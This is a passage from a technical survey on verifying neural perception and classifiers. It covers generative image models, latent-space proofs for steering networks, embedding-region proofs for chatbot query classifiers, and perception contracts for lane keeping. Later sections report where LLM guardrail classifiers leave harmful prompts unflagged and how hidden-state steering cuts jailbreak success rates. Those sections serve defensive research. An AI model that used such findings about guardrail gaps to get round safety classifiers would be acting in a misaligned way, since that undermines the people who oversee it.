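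### With or without latent variables

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that a GAN's latent variables harm verification when they are only noise. These variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their range should be, and a cautiously wide range forces the verifier to consider many images that the camera never produces. Their deterministic world model removes these variables and generates exactly one image for each state.

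They compared the deterministic model with a GAN on a CARLA braking task and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The deterministic model's images had a mean squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and the computed bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The benefit to the whole control loop was uneven. In a simulated drive on the braking task, the car's path differed from its path with real frames by 4.45% of the state range with the deterministic model and 5.26% with the GAN.

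The training partly explains the good results. Geng and colleagues give more weight to pixels that affect the controller, and add a penalty whenever the controller acts differently on the generated image than on the real one. This is reasonable because a proof about braking doesn't need an accurate sky, but it makes the generator specific to one controller. When the researchers raised the penalty to a thousand times its usual value, the controller's actions stayed accurate while the image error grew several times over, and they describe the resulting model as fitting the controller rather than the camera.

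Removing the latent variables loses image variation in some tasks but not in others. In the pole-balancing exercise, the simulator draws only one image per state, so there is no variation to lose. On a road, a car at the same distance can produce a bright image at noon and a dim one at dusk, and this variation is a large part of what makes perception difficult. Akinwande and colleagues object to deterministic models because such models leave it out.

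Their own model keeps latent variables but gives each a physical meaning. The colour braking task has one, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The researchers recorded 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, each with a fixed sun altitude, and trained the generator on images labelled with distance, speed and sun altitude. The state determines the image's layout. The sun altitude enters near the end of the network, where it only rescales and shifts whole layers of the image.

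This lets engineers understand what a proof covers. They can compare "all sun altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees" with the operational design domain and see that it leaves out conditions such as rain, fog and night. They could not work out the weather from "all latent values between −0.01 and 0.01". The proof also covers more than it needs to, because the verifier lets the sun change altitude arbitrarily between frames.

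Even when a range is readable, the images generated for it may be wrong. A low sun, for example, casts long shadows, which move edges around in the picture. A generator that can only rescale and shift its layers has to imitate this by fading fixed patterns in and out. Akinwande and colleagues measured how close the generated images come to held-out frames on average, and state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces. Such a guarantee would need a limit on the error for every image under the stated conditions. On the colour task, the typical pixel error is about 12% of the full brightness range, and a proof that allowed for that much error in every pixel would have to cover a much larger set of images. The held-out frames also come from a simulator, so the comparison does not measure how close the generated images are to those from a real camera.

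### What attention costs

The colour result also concerns a different perception network from the one in the original benchmark. The original network uses attention, computing how strongly each part of an image should influence the others. Akinwande and colleagues substituted a convolutional network because verifiers handle convolutional layers much better, as there are still no good ways to bound attention. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

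They measured the cost of attention by giving three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

Attention cut the number of verified cells by about half at equal size and accuracy. The large network was the most accurate, but it had only a twelfth as many verified cells as the convolutional one. A designer who wants a proof therefore has an incentive to choose the convolutional network, even though its distance errors are more than twice as large. That may still be the right choice if the proof shows that the larger error is harmless, but the comparison has to include both accuracy and the number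 of verified cells.

### Replacing the generator with geometry

If the position, shape and colour of every object in a scene are known, the camera image can be computed from the laws of perspective, so a model of it doesn't have to be learned. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this to verify a network that lands an aircraft. It expresses the geometry of a camera looking at a runway as a mathematical model and combines this with the network, so that existing verifiers can check the two together. The model is exact, but its images contain only black and white pixels and a runway made of simple shapes.

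*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, extends the idea to detailed scenes built from coloured triangles, as in computer graphics. For a small region of possible camera positions, the method computes an interval image, which gives each pixel a range of colours instead of one. Suppose a red sign stands 10 m away, in front of a green wall at 20 m. A pixel in the middle of the sign is red from every position in the region, because the sign hides the wall. A pixel at the sign's edge is red from some positions and green from others, so its range must include both. Because the method stores separate ranges for red, green and blue, the pixel's range also includes yellow, which the camera never sees there.

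Habeeb and colleagues prove that the interval image is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every image the modelled camera can take from the region. No generator in this section has a comparable guarantee. A verifier then computes which directions the steering network could choose, and the analysis moves the region accordingly. If the analysis finds a possible collision, it divides the region into smaller pieces to check whether the collision is real.

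They tested the method on a road-following drone and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line, each with a camera of about 49 by 49 pixels. The largest scene, a part of London built from OpenStreetMap data, contains 95,850 edges. Proving that a 10.5 m flight through it was safe took about 76 hours. In five other tests over 25.5 m, the tool had found neither a proof nor a collision after 20 hours. The camera must always point in the same direction, and nothing in the scene may move.

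*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) presents a method that handles moving objects well. The method divides the scene into objects and describes how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes. One task uses a two-part robot arm. The upper part rotates about a fixed point, while the lower part rotates and also moves with the end of the upper one. For a range of joint angles, the method bounds the colour of every pixel of each part, then layers the parts to get bounds on the whole image.

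These bounds also contain every image the model allows, whereas Estornell and colleagues point out that methods based on learned generators may miss some. Computing the bounds for images of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The resulting limits on the arm's movement were useful for several steps before they became loose. The mathematics also covers bounded changes in brightness and contrast, but the experiments include only movement.

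Both methods rely on a list of assumptions about the scene instead of a trained generator. Their models leave out lens blur and distortion, faded paint, and people who may walk into view. But someone can check the assumptions one at a time, by measuring where a shelf stands or checking the colour of a floor marking. This is practical in a warehouse with fixed shelves and lighting, but rarely on a public road.

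## Steering in a simulator: proofs over an autoencoder's latent space

The taxiing and braking generators were trained on images labelled with the vehicle's physical state. SEVIN, the method in Parameshwaran and Wang's *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), does not use such labels. It learns latent features from the images alone, then groups them by steering command. A verifier can then check whether a network steers to the right for everything in the "steer right" group.

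Toledo, Shriver and colleagues had already placed a trained decoder in front of the network under test in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021). SEVIN adds the groups and a theorem meant to extend each proof to the original camera images. The theorem holds for images the decoder generates, but extending it to camera images requires a further assumption, which Parameshwaran and Wang state but do not report checking.

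### From 5,120 pixels to eight numbers

The images come from the CARLA simulator, where an autopilot drove a car around a purpose-built track and recorded the front camera's view and the steering command. Parameshwaran and Wang cropped the images to little more than the lane markings and shrank them to 80 by 64 grey pixels. They then trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses an image x into eight numbers, the latent features z, and its decoder D redraws the image from z. Training rewards accurate redrawing. It also pulls the latent points towards a chosen probability distribution, so similar images tend to end up close together.

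Negative steering values mean left and positive values mean right. To check that a network keeps its steering between 0.1 and 0.4 on images that belong to that range, SEVIN works as follows:

1. Collect the images with steering values between 0.1 and 0.4, and encode them.
2. Keep the latent points that lie within two standard deviations of the group's mean.
3. Compute the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
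4. Join the decoder to the steering network F, and compute bounds on F(D(z)) for every z in the hull. If the bounds lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the proof is complete.

### What the verifier could prove

Parameshwaran and Wang tested two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, against five requirements. Two "safety" requirements forbid steering right on the left-turn group and left on the right-turn group. Three "performance" requirements require the output to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4 on the matching group. On unaltered images, α,β-CROWN proved all five for both networks, taking 0.37 to 0.82 seconds each.

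The researchers then changed the brightness of the images or added vertical motion blur. For each level of change, they trained a new autoencoder on both clean and altered images and built new hulls.

| Change to the images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80–120% | 0.1 to 0.4 not proved | all proved |
| Brightness 60–140% | 0.1 to 0.4 not proved | all proved |
| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | 0.1 to 0.4 and "never left" not proved |
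| Blur of 1–2 pixels | all proved | all proved |
| Blur of 3–4 pixels | 0.1 to 0.4 not proved | all proved |
| Blur of 5–6 pixels | not tested | all proved |

45 of the 50 checks succeeded, and all five failures were on right turns. The paper's text also mentions failures for NvidiaNet under the lightest blur and for ResNet18 under the heaviest, but its table lists both as proved. Parameshwaran and Wang use one label for everything the verifier did not prove and show no counterexample images, so readers can't tell whether the networks steer wrongly in these five cases or the verifier was inconclusive.

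For comparison, Parameshwaran and Wang also checked the two safety requirements directly on the pixels of brightness-altered images. Each check took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, roughly seven to eleven times as long as SEVIN needed at the mildest brightness level. The speedup is modest for an input 640 times smaller, partly because SEVIN's verifier also has to process the decoder's layers. They don't give the width of the pixel ranges, so the two methods can be compared on speed but not on how many images each proof covers.

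### Camera images that the decoder cannot draw

The equivalence theorem states that, for a hull C,

min F(x) over all x in D(C) = min F(D(z)) over all z in C.

The equation is true by substitution. D(C) is by definition the set of images D(z) with z in C, so both sides cover the same steering values. The published proof relies on the networks being piecewise linear and on the decoder being one-to-one within each linear piece, but neither assumption is necessary. The equation would hold for any decoder, even one that generates images unrelated to driving.

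The mistake comes at the end of the proof, where Parameshwaran and Wang replace D(C) with the group's original camera images. A decoder with eight inputs can vary its output in at most eight independent ways, however many pixels the image has. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) describes the outputs of such a generator as a surface with no more dimensions than the latent space. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) includes a proof that such a surface has zero volume in pixel space. A little sensor noise is therefore enough to move a camera image off the surface.

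A proof over decoded images may not hold for camera images, as a toy case with two pixels and one latent variable shows. The encoder averages the two pixels, and the decoder sets both pixels to that average. The steering network subtracts the left pixel from the right and multiplies the result by four, with positive outputs steering right. The difference is zero on every decoded image, so a verifier can prove that the network steers straight on all of them. But on a camera image with a left pixel of 0.5 and a right pixel of 0.6, the network steers right by 0.4.

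*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) avoids this problem by using a flow, a generator that can run backwards, so every image has its own latent point. The design also lets an engineer restrict a proof to, say, the most typical 99% of images under the learned distribution. But a flow needs as many latent variables as there are pixels, so for the CARLA images the verifier would again have to handle 5,120 inputs.

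### What the hulls contain

Another lemma in the SEVIN paper states that every point in a hull decodes to an image whose action lies in the group's range. The argument is that each point is a weighted average of samples whose actions all lie in that range. This would follow if the action were a linear function of the latent features. Suppose instead that the action is z², where z is the only latent feature, and that the group's range is 0.1 to 0.4. The samples −0.5 and 0.5 both have the action 0.25, which is in the range, but the point halfway between them has the action 0, which is not.

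If "action" means the steering network's output, the lemma assumes what the verifier is supposed to prove. If it means the right action for the road in the picture, someone has to check it by looking at decoded images.

The assumption may often be nearly true. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, found approximately convex class regions in networks that process images, sound, text and other data. Approximate convexity still allows exceptions, and averages of many samples may be more likely to be exceptions than averages of two. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that averaging the pixels of two images that a network put in the same class gave an image in that class about 80% of the time, but averaging five or more usually did not. A point in an eight-dimensional hull can be a weighted average of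 up to nine samples. Averaging should work better on latent features than on pixels, but how much better has to be measured for each autoencoder.

Some points between samples may not decode to a plausible road. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) proves that if the real data fall into separate clusters, some region of a GAN's latent space must generate images that belong to none of them, because a continuous generator can't jump from one cluster to the next. The same limit applies to SEVIN's decoder. Implausible images don't invalidate a successful proof, which just covers more than it has to, but they can make a proof fail even when the property holds for every plausible image.

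SEVIN's grouping of images raises a more basic difficulty. The paper describes each image's label as the steering command recorded in the simulator, but its formula groups images by whether the output of F, the network under test, falls in the chosen range. Suppose F steers left on 20 images of right-hand bends. Grouping by recorded command would put these images in the right-turn group, where they could expose the error, but grouping by F's output puts them in the left-turn group, where steering left counts as correct.

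Even a network that always steers straight would meet all five requirements under the second definition. Its output of 0 satisfies both safety requirements and falls within the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and the other two groups would be empty. For a network that does turn, the requirements are only partly circular, since the verifier also checks redrawn images and the points between samples. But they test only whether the network is consistent, so a network that is consistently wrong could pass. The formula also gives each network its own groups, so the results for NvidiaNet and ResNet18 may not come from the same test.

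The hulls may also leave out most of the images they are meant to represent. In one dimension, 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, but in eight dimensions with equal spread in each, only about 14% does. Parameshwaran and Wang suggest widening each hull slightly to include variations and edge cases. Widening the hulls adds more decoder outputs to the proof, but the proof still doesn't cover camera images that the decoder cannot produce.

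### When a proof carries over to camera images

A proof over a hull can still apply to camera images if redrawing an image barely changes what the steering network does. Assume that for every image x in the operational design domain,

|F(D(E(x))) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the verifier has also proved that F(D(z)) lies between a and b for every z in the hull C. Now take any camera image x whose latent point E(x) lies in C. Setting z = E(x) shows that F(D(E(x))) lies between a and b. Since F(x) differs from this value by at most ε, it follows that

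a − ε ≤ F(x) ≤ b + ε.

The argument only requires the encoder to return one fixed point for each image, such as the mean of the distribution it computes. It doesn't use the lemma about hulls, and it works for a region of any shape.

If ε is 0.02, a proof for the range 0.1 to 0.4 guarantees 0.08 to 0.42 on camera images, which is only slightly weaker. The difference matters more for safety requirements, because a proof that the network never steers left guarantees only that it never steers left by more than 0.02 on those images. To rule out steering left altogether, the verifier would have to prove a steering value of at least 0.02 on the whole hull, which is impossible if the group includes roads that are almost straight.

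The guarantee also depends on where the encoder places an image, which may not match the direction of the road. If the encoder places an image of a left-hand bend in the right-turn hull, as the tar line in the Audi example might make it do, the theorem guarantees that the car will steer right, to within ε.

Parameshwaran and Wang do list a bound of this kind among their assumptions. They aim for an ε of about 1% of the network's output and call it measurable, but report no measurement and never use the bound in their equivalence proof. A 1% target also becomes very strict on a straight road, where the output is close to zero.

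Measuring the difference on a dataset would be worthwhile, but the largest difference found is only a lower bound on ε, because another image may produce a larger one. As with the braking car's distance errors, a large independent sample can show that larger differences are rare under the conditions sampled, but the derivation holds only if they never occur.

To prove the bound, a verifier would need a formula for all images in the operational design domain, which is the specification problem again. Using all possible pixel values instead would almost certainly make the bound false, since the encoder assigns a latent point even to random noise and the decoder turns that point into something more like a road. Proofs for small neighbourhoods are possible. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) proves, for one handwritten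 digit at a time, that the redrawn digit stays close to the original under small changes to its latent features.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) tests learned sets of images with a measure much like the recall of the taxiing generator. Wong and Kolter prove that if a suitable autoencoder is trained well enough, real images are close to decoded ones. This holds only for images on which the training objective reaches the required level, so unseen images again need measurement. Also, the distance is in pixels, whereas ε concerns steering.

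Pixel accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy in the controller's output. Geng and colleagues trained generators for a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill and the controller's commands range from −1 to 1. A generator trained only to draw accurate images changed the command by 0.248 on average. Adding their penalty for changed commands cut the average to 0.018, although the pixel error rose slightly. SEVIN's autoencoder could use the same penalty. But these figures are averages over test images, so even with an average of 0.018, the command could be off by 1 on one image in a hundred.

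Another option is to use statistical bounds, which need not hold for every image. Ma, Wu and colleagues combine generated images with bounds that make no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and call the method semi-probabilistic verification.

The car can also check the condition for each image as it drives, which was impossible for the distance error in the braking example. It has the image and all three networks on board, so it can compute F(x) and F(D(E(x))) and compare them. However, the car can also detect directly from E(x) and F(x), without the proof, that the encoder has placed the image among right turns while the steering network outputs a left turn. The proof helps engineers who want to know before the first drive how the network will behave.

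### Searching for failures among plausible images

SEVIN is better justified as a way to find errors than as a method of proof. According to Toledo and colleagues, a proof needs an input model that includes every input that can occur, even if it also includes some that cannot, while a search needs one that includes only inputs that can occur, so that every failure it finds is real. Parameshwaran and Wang describe their hulls, before widening, as under-approximations of the latent region for each steering range, which suits a search better than a proof.

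Searching for counterexamples through a decoder is much more useful than searching over raw pixels. Toledo and colleagues ran seven verification and search tools on a clothing classifier and a network that steers a drone. With a decoder in front, the tools found counterexamples that looked much more like the real data. Abu Zaid and colleagues found the same contrast when they searched for handwritten 0s and 9s that a classifier recognises with low confidence. An ordinary verifier returned meaningless noise, while the search through their flow returned typical digits.

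A generated image can look valid but have the wrong label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five tools that create test images, some by searching a generator's latent space. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but the images did not always keep their intended label. For example, a 4 may have become a 9, in which case a classifier that labels it 9 is correct. The automated checks agreed with human assessors 78% of the time, so a person still has to look at the failures.

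For the steering networks, an engineer could decode each counterexample, judge whether it shows a right-hand bend, and recreate the scene in CARLA. Running the network on the simulator's own image would show whether it also fails without the decoder. Because each check takes a second or two, engineers could repeat the search after every round of training. They might start with right turns in unusual light, given the five unproved cases.

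Even a confirmed failure concerns only one image and one command. Parameshwaran and Wang leave closed-loop verification to future work. Akinwande and colleagues doubt that existing alternatives to GANs, including autoencoders, are ready for it, because these models either miss some of the variation in camera images or are too hard to verify that way.

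## Text classifiers: proofs over sentence embeddings

When a verifier finds a failure in a text classifier, the failure is usually a list of numbers that nobody can turn back into a sentence, whereas an engineer can decode a failure in an image autoencoder's latent space and look at the picture.

Text consists of tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A language network first converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers. Verifiers work on embeddings because they compute bounds over a continuous region, but most points in an embedding space correspond to no text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of this space and the sentences it should represent. The gap does much less harm when the embedding comes from a table of words than when it comes from a trained sentence encoder.

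### Word tables: every listed rewording lies inside

Some text classifiers look up each word's vector in a fixed table. Suppose a film review contains the word "good", and an engineer wants the classifier's verdict to stay the same if "great" or "fine" replaces it. With two numbers per word, the vectors might be (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.4). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second.

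*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes how to enclose the allowed substitutions in intervals like these and compute bounds through the network layer by layer. If the classification is the same throughout the intervals, no combination of the allowed words can change it. A single run covers all of the roughly 3.5 billion versions of a 20-word review with three choices per word.

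A proof that succeeds is valid despite the embedding gap, but the gap can make the proof fail. The box above also contains (0.5, 0.4), which is not a word, and the classifier may give a different verdict there, which would make the proof fail. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) encloses the substitutions in a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, which can fit them more tightly than a box.

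The list of substitutions remains unverified. It does not cover reordered sentences or new phrases, and someone has to judge whether each substitution preserves the meaning. For example, Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

Interval bounds also widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for the language model BERT because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. For larger models, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, with 1,000 reworded copies per input. Such a certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, and only for the majority vote, not for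 any single answer from the model.

### Sentence encoders: a region built from samples

Casadio and colleagues studied two kinds of question that a chatbot may have to recognise. Some laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about being artificial, so a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. It may also need to recognise medical questions to avoid giving medical advice. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 queries, of which the researchers treated 3,400 as questions about the chatbot's identity. The medical dataset contains 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others.

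Their main experiments use Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22 million parameters, to turn each sentence into one embedding. A small classifier with 30 inputs and a hidden layer of 128 neurons then predicts the type of query. The proof covers the classifier but, like the Audi proof, leaves out the encoder.

Nobody can list every way of asking "Are you a robot?", and nothing guarantees that the encoder will place a new wording near the old ones. Casadio and colleagues therefore build each region from examples:

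1. Take a query such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate rewordings of it, by adding typos, deleting or swapping words, or having a language model rephrase it.
2. Encode the query and its rewordings.
3. Rotate the axes to match the directions in which these points vary most, then draw the smallest box around the points.

The rotation helps because a box aligned with a diagonal fits points spread along it much more tightly than a box aligned with the original axes. A convex hull, as in SEVIN, would fit even more closely, but finding one requires too much computation in this many dimensions.

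### The trade-off between proof and coverage

The researchers measure verifiability, the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that every point gets the right class. They also measure generalisability, the share of a large set of rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. For comparison, they tested cubes of a fixed size around each query and a single box around all queries of the class, shrunk until it contained no training query of the other class. These are the results with ERAN, a verifier that relies on over-approximation:

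| Regions | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One shrunken box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The verifier can prove almost all of the smallest cubes, but these cubes contain almost no rewordings (10 of 11,209 on the medical dataset). Larger regions contain many more, but the verifier can prove very few of those regions.

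Boxes built from rewordings ease the trade-off. For robot questions, they have about the same average volume as the ±0.05 cubes but contain more rewordings. The medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of those cubes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many, so a region's shape matters as well as its size.

However, generalisability counts every region, including those the verifier could not prove. Nearly half of the reworded robot questions fall inside some box, but ERAN proved fewer than one box in fifty. The rewordings also come from the same queries as the boxes, so the figures do not measure how often a new user's question would fall inside a box.

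A stronger verifier and adversarial training both increase the share of boxes that can be proved. Marabou, which does not rely on over-approximation alone, proved 11.69% of the robot boxes and 61.57% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues then used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches each box for the point the classifier handles worst and trains on it. The shares rose to 45.12% and 82.24%, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When they instead added the rewordings to the training data, the medical share fell to 38.22%, probably because this corrects the classifier only at the added points, while a proof must also cover the points between them.

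In a later experiment, the researchers added rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot, and counted only the rewordings inside proved boxes. For their best classifiers, 73.47% of medical boxes were proved, and those boxes contained 70.60% of medical rewordings. For robot questions, the figures were 21.89% and 21.65%. The two percentages are close in each case, apparently because the rewordings counted are the ones the researchers generated to build the boxes, and each box contains the points used to build it. These results therefore provide little evidence about new paraphrases.

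With ordinary training, Marabou proved 58.71% of the medical boxes for the 22-million-parameter encoder but only 13.44% for the 2.7-billion-parameter one, whose boxes were far larger.

### Sentences in the wrong box, or in none

A box may also contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues call the share of boxes with at least one such sentence the embedding error. They found misplaced sentences in at most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes and in none of the medical ones. One was "You a chump", a reworded version of "Are you a chump?". Any proof for that box guarantees that the classifier will treat the insult as a question about being a robot.

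The rewordings are one source of error. Vicuna, for example, rephrased the medical query "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!". Two people checked a sample of its rephrased robot questions. One judged that 78% kept their label and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Casadio and colleagues filter out rewordings whose embeddings point in too different a direction from the original's. This raised the share of boxes proved, but the filter relies on the same encoder that positions the boxes, so it can miss the encoder's mistakes, much as Audi's characterizer could.

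For a chatbot, an unnecessary disclosure is mostly an inconvenience. The dangerous case is a real robot question that lands outside every proved box, where the proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise it, though it still may. On reworded test queries, adversarial training raised the share of robot questions that the classifier recognised from 71.86% to 94.66%, but it also caused more false alarms. This measured improvement doesn't depend on the proof.

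Casadio and colleagues propose placing the verified classifier in front of a large language model, so that sensitive questions go to a system with fixed answers. But a computer can check directly whether a query's embedding lies in a box and, if it does, send the query to the fixed answers without consulting the classifier. The researchers mention using the boxes alone as one option, and in that design the proof about the classifier adds nothing. The proof is more useful when the classifier runs by itself, because it shows that the classifier will catch every query whose embedding lies in a proved box.

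### Guardrails for large language models

Many companies already screen prompts with guardrail classifiers, which are often language models themselves. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, start the proof at the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the classifier computes its final score. Only a weighted sum and a function that turns it into a probability remain, so the lowest score in a box has an exact formula:

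z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where wᵢ are the weights, lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box in each direction, and b is a constant. With weights 2 and −1, a constant of −0.3, and a box from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 0.8, the lowest score is 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the classifier flags only scores above zero, the box contains a point that it would let through.

Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers for toxic text based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the hidden states of 10,000 harmful prompts. None of the three classifiers passed verification, whether the researchers used one box or several smaller ones. They call the failures "safety holes", but they proved only that the box contains a failing point. They cannot recover a prompt from that point, and there may be no prompt that produces it, as with the solver's counterexample for Audi's network. A single box around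 all the harmful prompts must also fail if the classifier misses even one of them.

Even a successful proof would have had limited coverage. When the researchers built a single box from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested it on 100 others, the box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of them.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful hidden states and calculated the probability that a point drawn from them scores above the threshold. They report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms. The calculation is exact for the fitted distributions, but how well they represent the prompts that attackers will write has to be tested.

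### Constraints on what a model generates

A constraint on hidden states can also change a model's answers while it generates them. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn flat boundaries from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The hidden states on the safe side of every boundary form a region called a polytope. Before the model produces each token, the method checks whether the current hidden state is inside the polytope and, if not, moves it towards the nearest point inside.

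Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of attack designed to make models produce harmful text. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. They trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective attacks on each model, so the results also show some transfer to other attacks.

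These results are all empirical. The method takes only a few approximate steps towards the polytope, so the adjusted hidden state may not lie inside it. Chen and colleagues say that existing theory on learning polytopes depends on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice. They also found that steering made many of Ministral's answers under attack incoherent, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote nonsense, not because it gave a safe answer.

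*LiSeCo* (2024), an earlier method, gives an exact formula for correcting the hidden state, which guarantees that the adjusted state satisfies the constraint. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the resulting text is less toxic, but experiments support that claim.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries. It trains a function b that should be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones, and limits how fast b may fall as it approaches zero. If the system follows the assumed equations of motion, b then never becomes negative. The guarantee depends on b capturing what people mean by safety, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, and on a simple model of how the hidden state moves from one token to the next. The training labels give reason to doubt that b does capture it, because they mark every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including a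 harmless opening phrase. In tests on four model families, the method substantially reduced the success of ten attacks and steered 58 to 79 times faster than the polytope method.

The boundaries may be fairly simple. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) re-encode the hidden states so that only a few features are active at a time. For Qwen3.5-9B, two flat boundaries were then enough for 12 of 14 categories of harm, with accuracy between about 95% and 99%. Fewer boundaries are easier to inspect, but accuracy on familiar kinds of text doesn't show how well the classifier withstands deliberate attacks, which Uehara and colleagues leave to future work.

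### Bounds on the text itself

Some recent methods avoid the embedding gap by reasoning about what the model writes. *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds on a model's output distribution by examining token sequences until it has settled every one whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to bound the probability of a harmful answer. The method uses a direction in latent space only to make harmful continuations appear more often during sampling, so a poorly chosen direction should make the search less efficient but not invalidate the bound. A separate safety classifier must still decide which answers count as harmful. Because a model's output distribution depends on the prompt, a bound for one wording of a question does not cover its paraphrases.

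## Lane keeping and crop-row following: contracts on perception error

Unlike most points in an embedding space, every estimate of a car's position has a clear meaning because it refers to a place on or beside the road. Engineers can therefore calculate how large the error in an estimate can be before it endangers the car. For the braking car, this was a single limit of 2.5 m. A perception contract instead sets limits that depend on the car's actual position.

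### What a perception contract requires

As before, the camera g and the network h turn the true state s and the surroundings e into the estimate h(g(s, e)). The controller is π and the dynamics are f. Let R be an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the system must never leave.

A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of allowed estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions that it must meet:

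- Conformance: for every s in R and all surroundings e in a stated range, the real estimate h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s).
- Correctness: for every s in R and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) lies in R.

Conformance and correctness together imply safety by induction. If the car is in R now, conformance means it receives an allowed estimate, and correctness then keeps it in R for the next step, where the same argument applies.

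Correctness involves neither images nor the network, so a solver can prove it from the controller, the dynamics and M. Conformance depends on the camera and the network, so researchers check it by taking images at known positions, running the network on them and counting how many estimates fall inside M(s).

It is hard to meet both conditions at once, because the sets of allowed estimates must be wide enough to include the real network's outputs but narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. Any network conforms to a contract that allows every estimate, and a contract that allows only the true value is correct whenever the controller is safe with perfect perception.

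Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) state in *Refining Perception Contracts* that conformance can be checked over a very crude over-approximation of the states the system can reach. This answers the concern that the argument is circular, since conformance has to hold wherever the car can go, and where it can go depends on its perception errors. With an invariant set, R itself is the set used for the check.

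### A car in a four-metre lane

Take a car whose only state is y, its distance in metres to the left of the lane centre (negative values are to the right). The lane is 4 m wide, so R contains all y from −2 to 2. Once a second, the controller moves the car sideways by half the estimated offset ŷ, back towards where it takes the centre to be:

y′ = y − ŷ/2.

Correctness requires −2 ≤ y − ŷ/2 ≤ 2, which is the same as 2y − 4 ≤ ŷ ≤ 2y + 4. Writing w = ŷ − y for the perception error gives

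y − 4 ≤ w ≤ y + 4.

In the middle of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by up to 4 m in either direction. At the left edge (y = 2), the error can range from −2 m (too far right) to 6 m (too far left). An estimate 6 m too far left only sends the car across to the right edge. But if the estimate is more than 2 m too far right, it places the car right of the centre, so the controller steers left, out of the lane.

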